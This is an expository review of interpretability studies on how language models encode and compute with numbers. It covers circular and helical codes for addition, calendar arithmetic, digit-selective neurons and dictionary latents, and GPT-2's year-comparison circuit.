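Two disagreements are real. Zhu and colleagues inferred a linear code because a more flexible probe did no better than a linear one, but the sinusoidal probes undercut that inference. A small general-purpose network may not find a periodic pattern in a few thousand examples, even if one exists. The other disagreement is over whether the sinusoidal code is universal. OLMo 2 32B adds and subtracts almost without error, although the sinusoidal probe can't read its embeddings. Either the model uses another code or its layers build the waves later, and probing the embeddings can't distinguish the two.

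## Addition and calendar sums: whether the model uses the digit code

Levy and Geva's reversed digits produced the intended number in at most 15% of cases, which is weak evidence that a model calculates with its digit circles. Addition allows a better test because angles can be added. If a model represents 47 and 36 as angles on a circle, those angles determine the angle of their sum. An experimenter can then check whether that angle appears in the hidden state and whether the answer depends on it.

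### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each number and each answer is a single token in all three models. Of the 10,000 sums, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They began with GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer. From 0 to 99, the main direction of variation rose almost in a straight line. A frequency analysis of the numbers below 361 also showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A line and a circle together make a helix, since a number that goes round the circle also climbs the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the hidden state for a number a as one line shared by four circles:

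h(a) = C · B(a),

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on a, and the matrix C assigns each value a direction in the hidden state. The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the values vary with a. To find C, they compressed the hidden states at each layer to 100 coordinates with PCA, fitted those coordinates by linear regression, and converted the result back to the full space.

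The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. Period 100 was strong in the frequency analysis, but they also picked it because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 vanished when they added a single number to the analysis. They call the frequency analysis preliminary, so the case for the helix depends on interventions.

### Adding by angle

Two numbers on a circle can be added by adding their angles and dropping any full turns. Earlier researchers had found this procedure, called the Clock algorithm, in small networks trained on remainders. For 47 + 36, it works as follows.

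| Period | Angle for 47 | Angle for 36 | Sum | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | 216° | remainder 3 |
| 10 | 252° | 216° | 468°, or 108° | last digit 3 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 129.6° | 298.8° | 83 |

A circle of period 100 removes the need for a separate carry step. If the tens digit has its own circle, as in Levy and Geva's code, 4 and 3 make 7, and the model still has to carry a 1 from the units to reach 8. A circle of period 100 represents the tens and units together, so adding the angles gives 83 directly.

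An error of 2 degrees on that circle turns 83 into 82 or 84, so the model still needs the three shorter circles for the last digit. But 73, 83 and 93 have the same angles on those three circles, so the model can't use them to tell these numbers apart. The numbers 25 and 125 share every angle in the table, so for sums above 99 the model has to get the hundreds digit from the line.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A forgotten carry would also give an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums with a carry were not significantly more common among those errors. They attribute the errors to the last step, where the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10. The numbers 10 above and below the right answer therefore also score well, and a slight tilt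 in the scores favors the smaller one.

A straight line fitted to GPT-J's number states had an R squared of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. On this range, that R squared still allows a typical error of about 1.6, which is too large for exact addition.

### Putting the helix into the model

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. For example, if the model is working on 12 + 36, replacing the hidden state at 12 with the one for 47 should raise its score for 83. They then inserted the fitted helix point instead of the real hidden state and measured how much of the rise remained, averaging over 100 pairs of sums that the model could solve.

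The table compares the helix with three other reduced versions of the hidden state: its first nine PCA components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. It gives the share of the real hidden state's effect that each version kept in GPT-J, measured at that version's best layer. A share above 100% means the reduced version raised the score more than the real state did.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
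|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix kept the most of the effect and the circles alone kept nearly as much, while the polynomial lost almost two thirds of it. The helix still beat PCA on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. Removing the helix directions from the hidden state hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state. These results are much better evidence that the model uses the helix than a probe can give.

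The helix did less well on the tasks in the lower rows. PCA beat it on three of them, and a polynomial did equally well on division. Even on the last task, which only requires copying a, the helix lost about a third of the effect. The hidden state evidently holds other information about the number that matters for these tasks.

The hidden state at the final token, where the model produces its answer, should contain the helix for a + b. It does in GPT-J, where nine terms based only on the sum sometimes worked better than 27 PCA components. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, which copy information between token positions, bring the helices for a and b to the final position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLP blocks, which process each position separately, build the helix for the sum in layers 14 to 18 and turn it into an answer in layers 19 to 27.

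The researchers could not isolate the central step in the network, which is adding the angles. With sines and cosines, this requires products, as in cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. The researchers suspect that Llama's different type of MLP supports additional methods.

### Months, weekdays and hours

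Calendar questions, unlike ordinary sums, can show whether a model adds around a circle of 12 or adds ordinary numbers and then converts the result to a month. To find the month six months after August, a model could treat each month as 30 degrees and add 180 + 240 = 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or February. It could also compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds the ordinary numbers and then converts the result.

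The model has circles of months and weekdays. A circular probe finds them consistently across layers at the token for the month or day in the question. At the final token, the probe finds no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer can already be changed from layer 18 on.

To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method trains a small set of directions in the hidden state, here at most 16 out of 4,096. The goal is that swapping the part of the hidden state along these directions between two prompts swaps only one chosen item, such as the starting month. They trained the directions separately for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. In the calendar tasks, the starting point and the number of steps could be swapped cleanly just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, swapping them mostly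 stopped working, and the answer could be swapped instead.

They then moved hidden states between tasks, although none of the directions had been trained for this. Moving the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer February. At layer 18, such transfers gave the predicted month, day or hour at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, the state from "six months after August" made the model answer an addition prompt with 14. These transfers worked in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and never produced the name of a month. The extra hundred makes sense if the angles encode the sum, since 14 and 114 have the same angle for every period that divides 100.

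The reverse transfer is also direct evidence against a circle of 12. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they would share a point on such a circle. But when Feucht and colleagues moved the states for these sums into addition prompts, the model gave different numbers for them.

Next they trained probes for sines and cosines on addition alone, and these clearly recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to the layer 18 states from calendar questions and found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. This transfer from quantities to months is evidence against separate feature families for the two, at least at this stage of the calculation.

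They also used the probes for steering. For "four months after March" the sum is 7, and moving the state to the angles for 6 should change July to June. For each period T, they replaced the point on the probe's plane with

α · r · (cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T)),

where n′ is the new sum, r is the point's original distance from the centre and α is the strength. Averaged over prompts, the probability moved to the intended answer in all four tasks. But α had to be 10, so the altered state lay far outside the usual range, and the results for single prompts were noisy. Steering mostly failed on "three months after January" and worked for most targets on "seven months after January".

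### Where the calendar sums fail

Llama-3.1-8B answers almost perfectly until a sum passes the end of the cycle.

| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Sum beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

A circle has no starting point, so a model that rotated along one should find four months after November as easy as four months after January. The drop in accuracy when the answer falls in the next year is what one would expect from ordinary addition followed by a conversion to a month. Among the month questions that the model got wrong, transferring its internal state into an addition prompt still produced the right sum in 63% of cases. In many of these errors, then, the model had found the sum but failed to convert it to a month. For twenty months after October, for example, the sum is 10 + 20 = 30, which converts to June.

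Weekdays are the weak part of the study. When Feucht and colleagues transferred weekday states into addition prompts, the results were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best when they treated Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and have no good explanation for them. Still, setting 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero reduced weekday accuracy from 92% to 41%, so the weekday task depends on the same components as addition.

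### Training the circles directly

If Llama gets month sums wrong because its circles are blurred, sharpening them should help. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using questions with sums up to 96. The original model was always right for sums up to 12, but its accuracy fell sharply for larger sums and was 36.3% overall.

Training a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, on the correct answers for sums up to 24 raised overall accuracy to 71.9% and made the base-10 circles for the sum cleaner. At layer 18, the R squared for these circles rose by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.04 for other periods.

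They then trained an adapter on the circles alone, with no signal from the answers. The training loss was

L = L_mean + λ · L_spread.

L_mean measures how far the average hidden state for each value lies from its ideal point on a circle, and L_spread keeps the scatter around each average close to a set level. The circles were for the starting month and the number of steps, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. This adapter reached 73.3%. The table compares it with an adapter of the same size in the same layer, trained on answers.

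| Sum | Original model | Trained on answers | Trained on circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 24 (used in training) | 79.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| 25 to 48 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 66.9% |
| 49 to 96 | 27.4% | 30.7% | 67.9% |
| All | 36.3% | 54.3% | 73.3% |

The 73.3% and 71.9% figures come from the best configuration of each method. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8% overall. Training on circles therefore works about as well as training on answers, and there is some sign that it generalizes further.

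The controls support the choice of circles. Accuracy fell to 28.4% with randomly chosen planes and to 10.2% with the right planes but shuffled values. Placing the values evenly along a line instead of on circles gave 60.5%, so much of the gain comes from making the two inputs easier to distinguish. The circular arrangement adds about 13 points.

Sharper circles can't be the whole explanation. When Todd and colleagues copied into the original model only the part of the trained model's state that lay in the supervised planes, accuracy rose from 36.3% to just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%, so training had evidently changed something outside the planes as well. Timing may also matter, since the transplant was at layer 18, and Feucht and colleagues found that the two inputs lose their influence once that layer's MLP has run.

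Another result doesn't fit well with the idea that the model mainly fails at converting sums to months. That conversion happens late, but adapters trained on answers corrected the errors when placed in roughly the first half of the network and did little in later layers. Better inputs may make the conversion easier, but the experiments don't show how.

The same pattern appeared when the model had to break lines at a fixed width. Training on an idealized helix for the number of characters in the line cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while transplanting the helix alone left it at 12.9.

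### The same sum in text and in an image

Months and plain numbers share features in Llama. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) asked whether text and image inputs also share features. They gave Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions with results up to 99, either as text or as a picture of the printed expression. For each format, they used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions that controlled the answer.

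Directions learned from text don't transfer fully to images, or the reverse. For the same operation, reusing them recovered 53.2% of the effect that the format's own directions had. Juan and colleagues then fitted a rotation Q and a single scale factor α, so that a change from one number to another in one format predicts the same change in the other:

change in B ≈ α · Q · (change in A).

With this correction, recovery rose to 91.4% on expressions held out from the fit. Rotation alone gave 71.8%, and scaling alone gave almost nothing. Rotation preserves relative distances, so the same numbers are close together in both formats, but the model represents them along partly different directions. A fixed probe trained on text could therefore fail on images even though the arrangement of the numbers is the same. The pictures contained ordinary numerals, so the result applies to reading sums in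 two formats and doesn't show how the model counts objects.

Because Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, the resemblance could reflect only the next digit. To check, Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions into 9 that affect the choice of the next digit and 13 that the output layer can't read. The 13 hidden directions still identified numbers held out from the test's training data 75.5% of the time, against 5% by chance. For pairs that share a first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping the hidden part left the 5 in place but changed the following digit as predicted in 77.6% of cases. The model had therefore computed more of the number than the digit it was writing.

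### Longer numbers

All these sums are small. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested addition on numbers longer than those in the models' training data. Accuracy was nearly perfect at lengths found in the training data and collapsed beyond them. They examined six remedies from the literature. Many extended the range of lengths at which the models added accurately, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. They conclude that favorable number representations are not enough to make a model follow the rule for addition.

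The angle method helps explain why a good code for digits isn't enough to add numbers that are split across tokens. In 1374 + 2846, Llama 3 splits the first number into 137 and 4, and the second into 284 and 6. The first pieces add up to 421, but the answer is 4220, so the model must account for the carry from 4 + 6 and write 422 before it writes the final 0. If one number has fewer digits, as in 1374 + 28, the pieces don't line up. Encoding each token cleanly on circles solves neither problem, and longer numbers require more carrying and aligning.

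### How far the causal evidence reaches

The evidence that a model uses the digit code is strongest for Llama-3.1-8B on short sums. Besides the transfers between tasks, Juan and colleagues report that the 11 directions most closely aligned with periodic features recovered 84% of the full effect on the model's answers. In the same test on Gemma4-12B-it, the figure was only 23%. They attribute the difference to a more distributed code in modern multimodal models. Tokenization is another possible cause, since Llama writes a two-digit answer as one token and Gemma writes it as two. The models differ too much for this comparison to separate the two explanations.

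Even in Llama, the interventions are stronger evidence for which information affects the answer than for how the model calculates with it. Nobody has shown how the model converts a sum of 14 into February, and Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forward. Their results do rule out a simple split between calendar features and number features, because Llama represents months on a circle where it reads the month's name but uses the features of ordinary numbers to add to that month.

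## Neurons and dictionary latents that respond to numerals

A circle or a helix spreads a number over many coordinates of the hidden state, so neither code needs a unit reserved for one number. Such units could exist all the same. Researchers have looked for them among the latents of trained dictionaries and among the model's own neurons. A neuron here means one unit inside an MLP block. For an input vector x, the block's output is a sum over its neurons,

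y = Σ Hᵢvᵢ, with Hᵢ = σ(x·kᵢ),

where kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i, vᵢ is the vector that it adds to the hidden state, and σ is a nonlinear function. The formula resembles an SAE's, but the neurons are part of the model, while an SAE's latents come from separate training.

A unit active on 17 could be responding to the numeral, to values near 17, to the last digit or to the surrounding context. These possibilities lead to different predictions. The table assumes Llama 3's tokenizer, which splits 2017 into 201 and 7.

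| Unit responds to | 17 bricks | seventeen bricks | 18 bricks | 27 bricks | the year 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the numeral 17 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| values near 17 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| the last digit 7 | yes | perhaps | no | yes | yes |
| years | no | no | no | no | yes |

### Last-digit latents

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence for digit units. A successor head is an attention head that turns an item into the next one in its sequence, such as 2 into 3 or Monday into Tuesday. They studied one such head in Pythia-1.4B and trained an SAE with 512 latents on the output of the model's first MLP block. The dataset contained the numbers from 0 to 500, with and without a leading space, along with number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months and other sequences, and they held out 10% of the tokens. They interpreted only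 the latents for numbers because numbers made up most of the data.

For each number up to 99, the search was for the latent whose removal most reduced the probability of the correct successor. Numbers with the same last digit usually shared this latent. Within a group such as 4, 14, 24, ..., 94, the most common latent was the top one for 58.5% of the numbers on average. Averaging over 100 training runs gave ten directions, f₀ to f₉, one for each last digit. This procedure ranks latents by how useful they are to one head, so it would miss a latent for approximate size that the head used little.

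The last-digit pattern also appears without the dictionary. A linear probe trained on the last digit found similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the latents. Among the 16 neurons in the first MLP block that mattered most for finding the successor, the most common period was also 10.

To test transfer, Gould and colleagues applied this probe, trained only on numerals, to number words, ordinals, Roman numerals, months and days. It gave the right last digit of the item's position for 94 of 102 tokens. The failures were January, December, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, V, X and XV. A decimal code makes the two months hard to place because January shares a last digit with November (months 1 and 11), and December with February (months 12 and 2). This does not explain the errors on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, since no two days of the week share a last digit.

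Probes for other remainders were less accurate on months and weekdays. A probe for remainders after division by 12 classified 8 of the 12 months correctly, compared with 10 for the last-digit probe, and one for division by 7 classified none of the weekdays correctly. Months therefore seem to share at least part of the decimal code used for numbers. Weekdays could still have a separate cycle, since a probe trained on numerals would not be expected to detect it.

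Gould and colleagues then edited the vectors. To turn "fifth" into "seventh", for example, they computed

x = h(fifth) − k·f₅ + k·f₇,

where h(fifth) is the output of the first MLP block and k sets the strength. The successor head should then favor "eighth", and it did. When the new last digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, although months needed twice the strength. Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed. For the numbers in the twenties, two thirds of them gave results ten too high. The head prefers outputs larger than its input, and the ten latents don't account for this preference, so it must also use other information about the number. On weekdays and letters, the latents could not steer the head.

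A second experiment used a learned linear map to separate a token's position in its sequence from the kind of sequence. The map recovered nearly every position for Roman numerals, which were not in its training data, except those of I, V and X, which are also letters. But when Gould and colleagues put these positions into other sequences and ran the successor head, it gave the right next item only 12.5% of the time, so a position that transfers well to a decoder may be much less useful to the model.

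### Addition latents and heuristic neurons

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described a related division among latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary trained to reproduce the computation of the MLP blocks. Some of the latents for addition respond to the operands' last digits, and others to their approximate size. In 36 + 59, for example, the last digits 6 and 9 mean the sum ends in 5, and the approximate sizes put it in the nineties, so the answer is 95. A latent for the last digits 6 and 9 works like an entry in a lookup table, since it can be used for every sum with those last digits.

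*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024), the "bag of heuristics" study, found neurons that respond to numbers within a range, others that respond to a particular remainder or digit pattern, and a few that respond to two equal operands. Each promotes a set of possible answers, and their combined effect produces the right one. The study mainly used symbolic expressions, so it is unclear whether the neurons serve arithmetic in general or only arithmetic written that way.

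Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. At the final token, they replaced the activation of one late-layer neuron at a time with its value from a different problem, and ranked the neurons by the effect on the answer's probability. They kept the neurons that ranked high in all three formats, of which there were 784 for addition in Llama-3-8B. Knocking out these shared neurons quickly damaged performance in every format, while knocking out equally many random neurons had little effect.

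Naganna and colleagues then used Nikankin's scheme to classify the shared neurons separately in each format. For Llama-3-8B, the table gives the share of neurons with exactly the same labels in all three formats, and the average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats, where 1 means identical labels and 0 means none in common. The chance figures come from shuffling the labels among neurons.

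| Operation | Same labels in all formats | By chance | Overlap between two formats | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.700 | 0.315 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.707 | 0.405 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.757 | 0.568 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.488 | 0.183 |

The agreement is well above chance, but for operations other than addition, at most about a quarter of the neurons kept exactly the same labels. The high overlap for multiplication also looks less impressive because its chance level is above one half. The paper's conclusion, "largely form-invariant", fits addition better than the other operations.

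Very few labels were for a single number. For addition in symbols, only 22 of the shared neurons' 2,304 labels were for one exact result, and none was for one exact operand. Nearly four fifths of the labels concerned the result, and the researchers derived those from the number tokens that a neuron's output favors. Most labels therefore describe a neuron's output, which may not match the numerals that activate it.

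Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from a successful run into the failed one. When the two runs had the same operands, this corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors and 80% to 85% of the multiplication errors, while copying random neurons did almost nothing. They infer that the errors come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. But a linear probe can read most answers at the final token from layer 19 on, and some of the copied neurons are in those layers, so the copying may simply transfer a finished answer. The result is good evidence that the formats share neurons for producing the output, but much weaker evidence about where the error arose.

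### Neurons labelled for years and money

If a neuron's label mentions years, it might seem to belong to a feature family for years. Neurons that carry such labels also turn up in ordinary addition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each sum, they estimated every neuron's contribution to the scores of the most likely next tokens, by multiplying its activation by a gradient from a simplified version of the model. They then measured how well the contribution separates sums with a given last digit from the rest:

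AUROC = P(contribution to a sum ending in 7 > contribution to another sum),

where each side is a random draw from its group. A useless neuron scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A score of 0 is just as informative, with the direction reversed.

For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron scored above 0.9. Because a search through thousands of neurons will always find some good scores, Arora and colleagues ran the same search for remainders after division by numbers other than 10. For divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the best scores were between 0.4 and 0.6. They found one neuron for odd sums and one for sums divisible by 5. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may respond to the approximate size of the sum instead.

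Llama's neurons can have positive or negative activations, and each sign has its own automatic label. The table lists some of the labels with high scores.

| Neuron | Sign | Automatic label, shortened | Role in sums | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 28, 10436 | negative | year format, as in 2017 or 1797 | last digit 7 | 0.990 |
| Layer 23, 9990 | negative | numerical data, dollar signs | last digit 7 | 0.997 |
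| Layer 24, 12344 | positive | contexts requiring a year or a percentage | last digit 6 | 0.968 |
| Layer 19, 10804 | negative | monetary values, dates | last digit 8 | 0.902 |
| Layer 19, 6862 | positive | page ranges in publication references | tens digit 7 | 0.884 |
| Layer 24, 8034 | positive | history around Lyndon B. Johnson | tens digit 6 | 0.882 |

The first neuron may favor every number token ending in 7, which would explain both its label and its role in sums without it representing years at all. Both example years end in 7, and the label appears to mark 201 and 179 as the active tokens, so the neuron would be active just before the model has to produce the 7. A sum such as 97 is a single token that also ends in 7.

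The neuron in the last row is harder to explain by spelling. Johnson was president from 1963 to 1969, and the neuron also contributes to sums in the sixties. But a year such as 1964 starts with the token 196, while the sum 64 is one token that begins with 6. The neuron might represent "sixty-something" in both cases, but the only evidence for this is one automatic label and a score from addition.

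No neuron in the table determines the answer alone. The first one supplies about 1.7% of the total contribution on sums that end in 7 and almost nothing on other sums. The evidence for its role in addition is an estimated contribution, which is weaker than evidence from intervening on the neuron.

### How the labels are made

The labels come from a database of descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, presented in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). A language model proposes 20 descriptions for each neuron. A second model, the simulator, tries to predict the neuron's activations from each description, and the description that gives the best predictions becomes the label. OpenAI's earlier *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used a similar method, with GPT-4 writing and scoring explanations for GPT-2's neurons. Choi and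 colleagues report that their descriptions match the quality of a human expert's on automated measures.

A description with a high score predicts the activations well on the test texts, but it can still be too broad. Suppose a neuron is active only on the one tenth of year tokens that are followed by a 7. The description "years" omits the digit, which is the more informative part, but would have a correlation of about 0.3 with the neuron's activity across ordinary text because it correctly rules out nearly everything that isn't a year. The score could be much higher if the test texts came mostly from passages where the neuron is active, since few years with other endings would appear.

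The score also can't show that a neuron is specific to years. Years are among the most common four-digit numbers in text, so a digit neuron will often be active on them, as it will on prices and page numbers. Arora and colleagues note that the automatic labels generally omit the neurons' last-digit role, which the researchers found only by sorting the sums themselves.

### Steady and peaked neurons

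The selection method matters even more for neurons that respond to magnitude. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) recorded neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters on the sentence "The number is n", for n from 1 to 40. In every model, they found a neuron that tracked n, with a correlation between 0.68 and 0.98 on numbers not used to select it.

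Ranking neurons by correlation favors those that rise or fall steadily. A neuron that peaks halfway through the range and falls off equally on both sides has a correlation of zero with n, however regular its response. In the top 30 neurons under this rule, Wu and colleagues found no peaked ones in any model. They then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted their activations:

activation ≈ β₀ + β₁n + β₂n².

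If β₂ is negative, the curve peaks at n = −β₁/(2β₂). They called a neuron peaked if the quadratic explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line and peaked between 5 and 36. Under the new rule, peaked neurons made up 43% of the top 30 in Llama-3.1-70B, 40% in Mistral-Small-24B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Six models, five of them from the Qwen family, had no peaked neurons in the top 30, although every model had some further down the ranking. The exact shares depend on the thresholds.

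Tokenization may contribute to the Qwen result, since Qwen splits numbers into digits and the final token of both 17 and 27 is 7. But it can't be the full explanation, because Gemma models also split numbers into digits, and the share of peaked neurons was 23% in Gemma-2-9B and zero in Gemma-2-27B.

A peaked neuron could still be responding to particular digit tokens. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared each neuron's responses to numbers written as digits ("17") and as words ("seventeen") across the whole range. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between the two response curves was 0.59 to 0.70. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, with a peak near 18, reached 0.96. But random neurons averaged 0.30 to 0.51, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on being tuned to a magnitude. The correlation was much higher for peaked neurons than for random ones in the Phi models,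 but only modestly higher in Ministral-8B. Across the Qwen models, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.64. These results favor the view that peaked neurons respond to a number's value rather than its written form, though their responses still depend a good deal on format.

As a reason to expect steady responses, Wu and colleagues give a version of the efficient-coding argument that Cacioli used for logarithmic spacing. If the model represents n by one coordinate φ(n), the best coordinate changes in proportion to the frequency p(n) of each number:

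φ′(n) ∝ p(n).

If p(n) is proportional to 1/n, φ(n) grows like log n. The argument applies to a single coordinate for the whole population of neurons. A weighted sum of the activations of many peaked neurons can produce such a coordinate, so the presence of peaked neurons is consistent with a number line.

Both selection rules would overlook narrower units. On the range from 1 to 40, a quadratic can explain about 3% of the variation in a neuron that is active only on 17, and about 0.2% for one that is active on 7, 17, 27 and 37. Neither would rank near the top 30. The audit therefore can't show how common units for single numerals or last digits are. It also didn't test whether the models use the number neurons. In its separate experiments on concepts such as Paris, forcing the most selective single neuron to be active made the text worse without producing the concept, but a direction spread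 over many neurons did produce it.

### Numeral, value, digit or context

Selectivity for the last digit has the best support of the four kinds. It appears in both dictionary latents and neurons, in different models. Editing the latents also changes a successor head's output in the expected way, at least upwards. Selectivity for value is also well supported if value means a broad range, since many peaked neurons respond to words as well as digits. The evidence that models use these neurons is weaker.

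Units that respond to only one numeral seem rare in the arithmetic circuits of Llama-3-8B, where about 1% of the labels were for an exact result. This sample covers only late layers at the final token of a sum, so it is little evidence about other contexts, such as a passage where 1984 is the title of a novel. A model doesn't need a dedicated neuron to distinguish 17 from 18, because their tokens have different vectors.

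The evidence is weakest for units that respond to a number's context. A feature family for years or money would need units whose activity depends on the number's role, and the only support for such units in these studies comes from automatic labels. Several of the neurons with these labels also contribute to sums that contain no year or price. The same problem applies to latents for calendar years in dictionaries trained on ordinary text, since a latent that is active on 1987 may be responding to its digits rather than to its use as a year.

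Neuron 10436 in layer 28 would be a good candidate for the test that keeps the digits fixed and varies their role. If it is a year neuron, suppressing it should make the model worse only at years ending in 7. If it is a last-digit neuron, suppressing it should also make the model worse at sums ending in 7.

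## Two-digit year endings in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should continue with an ending above 32. They traced how the model does this, then tested the same digits in other roles by putting them into prices, lists and sentences that run backwards in time.

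The task depends on GPT-2's tokenizer splitting less frequent years into two-digit tokens. For example, it splits 1732 into 17 and 32, so after 17 the model can finish the year with one more token. It always keeps 1700 as a single token, so 00 would be an unnatural continuation of 17. Hanna and colleagues therefore left out all single-token years, including 1700 and 1987. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining year of each century so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong ending. The last two digits of the start year, which they call YY, run from 02 to 98.

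This choice limits what the task can show about years, because the token 32 is the same in 1732 and 1632, and the model can answer correctly without representing either year as a whole. Dictionary latents for four-digit years in GPT-2 are a separate topic.

Hanna and colleagues used two measures, where p(y) is the probability of the ending y:

probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY,

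cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1).

Cutoff sharpness is needed as a second measure because a model that always answered 99 would have a perfect probability difference without using the start year. Its cutoff sharpness would be close to zero. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 had a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%, and its most likely ending was always valid. Probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because the model had learned how long wars and dynasties usually last.

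### From the start year to the answer

To find the components involved, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends along a chosen route. They took the replacement input from the same sentence with 1701 as the start year. A component that normally favors endings above 32 then favors endings above 01, and the model's score drops if it relies on that component.

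The resulting circuit works in three steps:

1. At the token for YY, the earliest layers process the number.
2. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy it to the final position. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, a method called the logit lens. The token that these outputs favored most was YY itself.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 turn YY into a preference for larger endings.

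Some MLPs contribute more than others. The table shows how much performance dropped when the researchers patched a block's direct route to the output, or its route through later MLPs.

| MLP block | Pattern in its output | Drop, direct route | Drop, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | a diagonal around YY | 14% | 39% |
| Layer 9 | favors endings above YY | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | favors endings above YY | 56% | 16% |

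The block in layer 11 favors roughly the first 50 years after YY, which limits how long the event can last.

GPT-2 combines many neurons to make the comparison, because a single neuron can't change its cutoff from prompt to prompt. A neuron's activation only scales the fixed vector it adds, so a neuron that favors endings above 60 can do so more or less strongly, but it can't favor endings above 32 for one prompt and above 75 for another. In layer 10, the sum of the ten most important neurons already gave a rough greater-than pattern, and the top 100 or 200 of the block's 3,072 neurons gave a sharper one.

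Hanna and colleagues then gave the real prompt only to the circuit's paths and the 1701 prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, and the cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. When they swapped the prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. A negative score makes sense if the model treats the start year as 1701, because it then favors many endings earlier than the real start year.

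There is much less evidence about which number code the MLPs use. Reduced to two dimensions, the MLPs' inputs lay in order of YY. GPT-2's static embeddings of the endings were also in order, except that 02 to 09 formed a separate cluster. But ablating these dimensions barely changed performance. Removing the linearly extractable information about YY from the heads' outputs lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%.

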